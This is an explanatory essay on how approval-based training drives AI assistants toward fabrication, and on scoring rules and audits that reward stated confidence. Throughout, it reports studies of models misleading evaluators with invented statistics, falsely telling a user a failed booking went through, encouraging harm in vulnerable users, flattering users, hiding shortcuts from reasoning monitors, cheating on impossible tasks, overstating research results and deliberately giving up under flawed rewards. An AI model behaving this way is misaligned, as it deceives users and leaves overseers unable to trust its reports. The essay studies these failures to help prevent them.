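On the other hand, a developer can train copies of one assistant on different ratings, while a company can't rerun a manager's career under different bosses. If one copy starts inventing market figures, the developer can discard it and go back to the earlier version.

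## What models trained on human approval have done

If the formulas in the last section are right, training on approval should produce more unfounded claims on questions that raters can't check. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after training on real or simulated ratings. OpenAI also unintentionally ran a version of this test on ChatGPT's users.

### More convincing but no more correct

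Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from two small open models before and after reinforcement learning. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

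For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena users' choices. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

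| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, untimed ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved many more of the wrong answers. In the first row, they ended up misjudging 58.5% of answers, which is worse than random guessing.

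Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. But a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In three minutes an evaluator could read about a fifth of it and had to take much of the argument on trust.

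Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version's were more believable. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed because of them. Reinforcement learning didn't introduce fabrication here, but it made fabrication harder to catch. We would expect this from raters who reject implausible figures, such as €2.4 trillion, but accept believable ones, such as €2.4 billion.

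The programming model changed in a similar way. Its faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier version's typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier version's passed 58.3%.

Human ratings can't have directly caused the programming result, because that reward came from automatic tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. So the problem seems to be rewarding answers after too little checking, whether by a person or a program.

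### Answering from a blank product sheet

A wrong answer in those experiments could still be an honest mistake. Liang and colleagues, whose index of bullshit compares a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to them, studied what happens when the assistant lacks the information to answer. In their scenarios, a shopper asks whether a product has a feature such as 5G support. The assistant's product sheet lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or doesn't mention it.

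The table shows what one small model, Llama-3-8B, told shoppers before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| What the sheet said | Claimed the feature was there | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

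Of these experiments, the one in the middle row is closest to the analyst's situation. The assistant had no basis for an answer, and the share of cases in which it admitted this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

The training also made a "yes" nearly useless to the shopper. If the three kinds of sheet are equally common, the sheet supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. If the assistant had said yes to everything, the sheet would have supported 33%.

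The model still had much of the information it had stopped passing on. When Liang and colleagues asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions, its probabilities had changed much less than its claims. On the shopping scenarios, the bullshit index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the definition used here, the model had learned to bluff. Sahoo's experiment could have missed a change like this.

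Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading talk. Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Empty rhetoric is attractive language with no content, and weasel words are vague phrases that avoid a firm claim. All four became more common after training:

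| Increase after training | Shopping | 100 other assistant roles | Political questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The increases were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios, which come from the same earlier project as the trained models, so the habit spread only weakly to other subjects. The counts are also rough. An AI model did the classifying, and it matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges hardly agreed with one another.

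The trained model said "I don't know" less but used more weasel words, vague language that committed it to nothing. This complicates the idea that approval removes hedges. One of the paper's examples is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases". That sentence contains several hedges, so a developer who only counted words like "may" could conclude that the model had become more modest.

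Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind worsened shoppers' decisions. Each unverified claim did about as much harm after training as before, but such claims became more common, so their total harm grew. Paltering became nearly twice as harmful, and weasel words no longer had a clear effect.

The researchers compared the same models before and after training for approval, so the training caused these changes. The comparison doesn't show how professional raters would have affected the models. The reward was a shopper's satisfaction before the product arrived, and the paper's main text doesn't specify whether people or simulated shoppers supplied it.

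Liang and colleagues also increased unverified claims without further training, by instructing commercial models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. These claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company could therefore make its assistant less truthful just by instructing it to serve the company's interests, even if its employees' ratings never reached a developer.

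### Learning who won't check

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used a method that works with ratings of single answers, because users rarely compare two. After each round of feedback, they updated the model and collected more.

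In one setting, the assistant tried to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error, so they couldn't check what the assistant said about the booking until later, such as when they got to the airport. Simulated users tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned the error. The trained assistant learned to say the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as though it hadn't tried yet.

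In another setting, the simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist. Most gave sensible feedback, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background and to encourage harmful behavior only in them.

If this carried over to offices, the average verification rate would be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves. In the earlier example, a guess is right half the time, and hedging scores better than guessing once raters check over 40% of answers. Suppose 90% of employees check 60% of answers and the rest never check. The average is 54%, which is above the threshold, but an assistant that could tell the two groups apart would score best by hedging with the first and guessing with the second.

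Standard tests may miss this problem. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the manipulation. Using another AI to filter out problematic conversations worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

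The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and no person gave any of the feedback. In most settings, a copy of the same Llama model played the user. Because the starting model behaved almost entirely acceptably, the experiment shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a model to deceive. It doesn't show how often ratings from real users do so. Williams and colleagues reply that it would be enough for a small minority of real users to give such feedback. Their claim is reasonable for the therapy setting, where they tested it.

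### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the earlier version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

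The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

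A modest extra reward can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total, the honest answer's lead is

0.2 × (1 − *w*) − 0.5 × *w* = 0.2 − 0.7*w*

The flattering answer takes the lead once *w* exceeds about 29%. Most of the reward would still come from a signal that prefers honesty.

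OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on approval. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. But the same kind of feedback had helped train the update, so these results added little new evidence. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

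OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

The episode is stronger evidence than a simulation is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect a widely used assistant. But it tells us less about cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and never published a comparison without the ratings. It also involved agreement more than made-up facts. A sycophantic assistant is more like Prendergast's yes man, who repeats the manager's estimate, than the analyst who invents one.

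### When training discourages the admission

A result from Google suggests what might happen if training discourages models from admitting doubt. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem.

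Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% describes vocabulary, so it overstates how much the open shortcuts declined. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end:

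| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

By this rough count, open shortcuts fell by only about 10% while silent ones quadrupled, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

Google also had a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But it was a small run, and Google didn't use it to produce any released model.

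Raters who give lower scores to "I'm not sure" could have a similar effect, because an assistant can drop the warning from a guess more easily than it can find the right answer. Liang and colleagues' assistant did something like this when its product sheet was blank.

The parallel is imperfect because Google's penalty affected reasoning, whereas raters usually judge the final answer. Hiding a shortcut is always bad for the developer, but removing a hedge can improve a correct answer. The experiment also didn't measure confidence, so we can't infer from it how strongly a dislike of hedges would affect an assistant.

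### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Tests of recent commercial models show improvement on some kinds of unfounded claim and serious problems on others.

Some of the improvement is in how models handle tasks that can't be done. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, compares how often that model and the earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on such tasks:

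| Impossible task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less on both the coding problems and the computer tasks, though it still cheated on more than a third of the coding problems when it wasn't told not to. The instruction not to cheat helped it more than it helped Opus 4.6, which cheated more often on the computer tasks after being given the instruction. These tests measure cheating rather than fabrication, because they contain no factual questions. But a model given an impossible task is in much the same position as the analyst, who has no honest way to produce the result her manager wants.

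Recent models' stated confidence can be almost useless. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers, by people aged 17, 28 and 45, to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex and state their confidence. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

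| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The least accurate of the six models was the most confident. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate, but it was underconfident by 27 points. Within five of the six models, Lee found that stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to accuracy.

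Three texts are too few to show how well a model is calibrated in general, and Lee chose them because their style misleads. The 17-year-old's answer is formal and full of hedges, so most of the models took it for an adult's. Each model saw the same three texts many times, so the comparison within a model mostly reflects how sure it was about each text. Still, people at work also ask questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and in this test a stated confidence of 88% was little evidence that the answer was right.

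Lee also told the models the right answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate of the six, named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. A manager might mistake such frankness for a sign of good judgment.

The last test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is closer to professional work. The research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

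Epoch could see the exaggeration because it had its own measure of success, but a manager who commissioned the same research might have only the write-up. Results on research projects or handwritten answers may not carry over to other work, so an employer who wants to know whether an assistant exaggerates in market reports has to test it on market reports.

### What caused it

It is hard to tell how much of this behavior comes from human ratings without a version of the model from before it was trained on them. Liang and colleagues' assistant claimed an unlisted feature 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% after it, so the training accounts for 63.6 points of the final rate. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the commercial models that Lee and Epoch tested because they have no earlier versions.

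Other causes could produce the same behavior in those models. Pretraining alone leaves a model prone to making things up. Developers also train models on automatic grading, and Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that this can teach a model to exploit a weak check without any human rater. An exaggerated research report could come from pretraining, automatic grading, or raters who liked impressive summaries. Mythos Preview's lower cheating rates are also hard to explain from outside, and they don't show that Anthropic's raters had become better at spotting errors.

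To help tell whether invented answers come from ratings or pretraining, researchers could compare questions that are equally obscure but differ in how easily a rater could check them. Raters can quickly check a book title, for instance, but not the size of a niche market. If ratings are a major cause, an assistant should invent market figures more often than book titles, because raters would have caught more of the invented titles. If it invents both equally often, pretraining is the more likely explanation, unless the raters hardly checked anything.

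None of these studies trained a model on feedback from real employees about their own work. The GPT-4o update came closest, since some ChatGPT users were presumably at work when they rated responses, but OpenAI's account doesn't report their feedback separately. Employees might be harder to fool than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, because they know their field and can take longer than three minutes. But employees aren't paid for rating responses correctly, whereas the evaluators earned up to twice as much for a correct judgment on the reading task.

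## Scoring rules that make it pay to state true confidence

Many tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose an assistant's best guess for the size of the Polish refrigerated warehousing market is €2.4 billion, and it thinks this figure has a 10% chance of being right. It can expect to score 0.1 points on average if it gives the figure and zero if it abstains. Under this rule, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

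Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep making things up, even after training that should have stopped them, because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth had an AI model score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer containing a made-up fact. A model that always guesses will therefore usually outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

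This cause of guessing doesn't require human raters, because a program with an answer key can do the scoring. Kalai and colleagues also put a lower limit on errors from pretraining alone. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also cite research in which training on human ratings reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories, so raters may discourage false claims on some subjects.

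But counting the tests doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. Developers use them to compare models but don't necessarily train on them. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers also commonly gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* with each question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

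*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the charge is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no charge | Average score with a charge of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The idea is old. Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions also has this form, with a threshold of 25%.

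Researchers had penalized errors before, but mostly in special tests for hallucination and without telling the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream tests that developers compete on to state the threshold in their instructions. If the threshold is secret, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution is best for every test. Stating the threshold lets one model do well on all of them by answering more questions when *t* is low and fewer when it is high.

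"Why Language Models Hallucinate" considers matching the penalty for an error to the real harm it does, but calls this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the task and the user. A single company can set the penalty more easily. If a wrong figure costs it three times as much as a right one gains, its confidence threshold for answering should be 75%.

The paper doesn't test the remedy on any model. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. A model can indeed abstain, but experiments are needed to show whether penalizing errors would make it do so.

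A threshold also reveals little about confidence. At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and an employee reading the two answers couldn't tell which model was more confident.

### The Brier score

To learn how sure a model is, a developer can ask for a probability and score that. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If the model's true belief is *p* and it reports *q*, its expected penalty is

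*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report. The term before it is a square, so it is smallest when *q* = *p*, where it equals zero. The model therefore does best by reporting its true belief, whatever that belief is.

Squaring matters here. Suppose the assistant believes that €2.4 billion has a 60% chance of being right, and compare the Brier score with a penalty equal to the plain, unsquared gap:

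| Confidence it reports | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty with the plain gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the plain gap, the assistant does best by claiming certainty, even though the penalty looks like a reasonable measure of calibration. A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper and the plain gap isn't. (The reward in PPO-C also rises or falls in a straight line with stated confidence, so it too favors extreme reports.)

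### Adding calibration to the reward

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with the usual point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The reward is

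(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (Brier penalty)

A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If a model reports its true confidence *p*, its expected reward is *p*². That rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence in it.

This approach is closely related to penalizing errors. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging Kalai and colleagues' rule over many thresholds produces rewards of this kind. RLCR's reward is the average when the threshold is drawn at random, with low thresholds more likely, and the model answers only if its stated confidence is higher than the threshold. A model that is 60% sure but states 90% would also answer at thresholds of 70% and 80%, where it loses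 points on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. After answering each question, the model wrote what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence as a number. The table shows its results on HotpotQA with both paragraphs included and on six other tests, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. Calibration error is again in percentage points.

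| Reward used in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right answers, plus half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 31 | 54% | 35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, the same as chance, after training that rewarded only right answers.

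Giving half a point for abstaining is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold, on a different scale. It improved calibration much less, probably because it teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Damani and colleagues had to tell that model not to abstain in order to measure its confidence, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

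In a second experiment, on math problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). A separate model trained only to judge the answers matched RLCR on calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But running a second large model is expensive, and the judging model did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tests.

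Most of these gains came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the model rewarded only for right answers had to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even when it wrote no analysis.

The results are weaker outside the training task. An error of 21 points is about half the starting model's, but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 36 to 23 points. A company that trained an assistant this way on contract questions shouldn't assume that the assistant's confidence in market figures would be reliable.

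### When giving up pays

Tan and colleagues found that if the two parts of the reward are poorly balanced, a model can score higher by deliberately failing a hard question and stating near-zero confidence than by trying to answer it and stating its true confidence.

The next table shows why. It gives the expected reward for a model that tries its best and reports its true belief. In all four schemes, giving up (writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence) earns zero. The log score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes a confident error much more heavily than the Brier score does.

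| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | Right answers minus the log penalty | Brier penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The model does better by giving up whenever its expected score for answering is negative. With twice the Brier penalty, this happens when its chance of being right is below 50%, and with the log penalty, below about 65%.

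Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, with each scheme. They measured its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing and on two sets of math problems:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
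| Twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Late in training, it answered some questions with "Unknown" at 0% confidence. It gave up on almost every DeepMath question but hardly changed on BigMath.

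The effect also depended on the model. The log penalty did not visibly reduce the accuracy of Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with the log penalty. Their model gave up almost every time on a toy task where it guessed the next draw from an unknown distribution, but it kept nearly all its accuracy on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when a model will find the loophole.

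To avoid rewarding a model for giving up, a scoring rule has to be proper, and a right answer at zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition because both earn zero. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks it, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns zero. Developers can also fix the log penalty by shrinking it and keeping stated confidence from getting too close to 0% or 100%. The model trained with that version showed no sign of giving up.

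The condition removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that training goes well. One reward that satisfied it, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, left the model with 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for training on right answers only.

Nobody chose the 50% cutoff below which the assistant gives up. An employer might not mind it, since an announced threshold of 50% would call for the same behavior, but the employee sees "0%" when the assistant could have offered a guess with a 40% chance of being right. The problem can also be hard to notice, since Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model gives up on the hardest questions.

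### Matching the model's own doubts

Another approach is to compare the model's stated confidence with its consistency. Suppose a developer asks for the market figure twenty times and gets €2.4 billion twelve times and various other figures the remaining eight times. The model is about 60% consistent, so a faithful statement of its confidence in €2.4 billion would be 60%.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models mainly to express their uncertainty faithfully. Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence scores are. Among answers whose scores are more faithful than average, training reinforces those with better predictions more strongly, up to twice as much.

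They trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets of questions, using a measure of faithfulness that runs from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Accuracy didn't suffer in either model. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

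A faithful model can still be badly calibrated. If it answers €2.4 billion all twenty times and is wrong each time, stating 100% confidence would be perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues therefore also kept correctness and calibration in the reward, and they caution that better self-assessment doesn't replace verification. When Llama's consistency was scored against the truth, the average Brier penalty was 0.26 after RLMF and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning, so more faithfulness didn't bring a closer match with the facts.

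### Turning numbers into words

Employees mostly read prose, and colleagues rarely attach a percentage to each sentence, so Liu and colleagues add a second stage that puts the confidence scores into words. Another AI model receives the answer, the score for each sentence and a list of suitable hedges, then rewrites the answer to match the scores. Faithfulness barely changed (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen), and human judges overwhelmingly preferred the wording to that of an earlier method, which tended to repeat the same few hedges. A company could adapt the style for lawyers or sales staff without retraining the model.

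Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start from the wording instead. Readers take "probably" to mean different things, so they represent the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities. Their method works in three steps:

1. Estimate how confident an answer sounds to readers.
2. Correct that estimate using past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.
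3. Find hedges that convey the corrected level, and have an AI model rewrite the answer with them.

If an assistant's unhedged statements sound 95% certain but only 60% of them have been true, the method would add a word like "probably". It improved calibration by up to 58% on three tests with five families of models. But AI models stood in for the readers, so it's less certain that people would interpret the hedges as intended.

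Because the method edits finished answers, a company can use it with an assistant it can't retrain. The method doesn't help much if the assistant sounds equally sure of everything, because every answer then gets the same "probably". In that case it needs a better signal than tone, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words or how often repeated answers agree.

### Someone has to know the answer

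All these methods require a person or program to check whether answers were right. RLMF is a partial exception because measuring a model's consistency doesn't take an answer key, but consistency alone doesn't reveal an error the model makes every time.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about whatever the grader counts as right. Suppose a company used employees' approval in place of the truth, and employees caught 40% of errors and approved everything else. If the assistant's guesses each had a 50% chance of being right, employees would approve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, of them. Under RLCR's reward, the assistant would do best by stating 80% confidence, and it would be perfectly calibrated about approval while half of these answers were wrong. The missed errors would also weaken the 3-point penalty, making answering worthwhile above 37.5% confidence instead of 75%.

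Workplace tasks differ widely in whether anything can settle the matter:

| Task | What shows whether the answer was right | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a function | Tests, if they are thorough | Minutes |
| Find the notice period in a contract | The contract | Minutes |
| Match payments to invoices | The bank records | The same day |
| Explain why a machine stopped | Whether the repair works | Days |
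| Forecast next quarter's sales | The accounts | Months |
| Estimate the size of a niche market | A careful study, if people agree on what to count | Perhaps never |
| Advise whether to enter the Polish market | Nothing that settles it | Never |

These rewards work well for the tasks near the top, because those tasks come up often and most have a clear answer. They also work for a forecast if someone writes it down and later checks it against what happened. The market figure is harder to score, because "refrigerated" may mean different things in different reports, and the rewards in these experiments count an answer as either wholly right or wholly wrong.

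Developers can't reliably score strategy advice either, but for different reasons. The company sees only what happened after the choice it made, so if it enters Poland and loses money, nobody learns whether staying out would have been worse. Good advice can also fail through bad luck, and a company makes too few such decisions for the luck to average out. A developer can instead score the smaller claims inside the advice, such as a 70% chance that warehouse rents in Warsaw will rise by at least 5% next year.

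## Collecting feedback from enterprise users that keeps a model calibrated

Most of the checking that these scoring rules depend on is ordinary office work, such as drawing a sample, looking things up and revisiting old estimates. Researchers have tested many of these steps separately, but none of the studies here combines them in a company and measures the effect on a model.

### An audit of 100 claims

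Suppose a firm has its assistant log a probability with every factual claim, even if employees never see the number. At the end of the month, the firm picks 100 claims at random from those logged at 90%. It takes no more than one from any answer, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Its experts check them and find that 75 are true. The margin of error for a 95% interval is

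1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.085

so the share of all such claims that are true is probably between roughly 66% and 84%. A calibrated assistant would do this badly less than once in 50,000 audits. This assistant is overconfident, most likely by about 15 points.

Checking a hundred claims is enough to detect an error of that size, but not to establish that an assistant is well calibrated. If 90 of them had been true, the margin of error would have been about 6 points either way, and halving it would take about 400 claims.

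The firm should also break the result down by subject:

| Subject | Claims checked | True | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 64 | 61 | 95% |
| Markets | 36 | 14 | 39% |

The firm would do better to lower the assistant's confidence only on market claims than to relabel every 90% as 75%. Relabeling them all would close the overall gap, but employees would then trust the contract claims too little and the market claims far too much. Next month the firm could check more market claims, as long as it weights each subject by its true share of claims when calculating the total.

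### What the same month's thumbs would have suggested

Say the assistant gave 10,000 answers that month, each with one claim at 90%, and 2,500 of the claims were wrong. Employees noticed 40% of the errors, so 9,000 answers looked right to them and 1,000 looked wrong. If they click thumbs up on 2% of the answers that look right, the approval rate depends on how often they click thumbs down when they notice a mistake:

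| Clicks when an answer looks wrong | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval |
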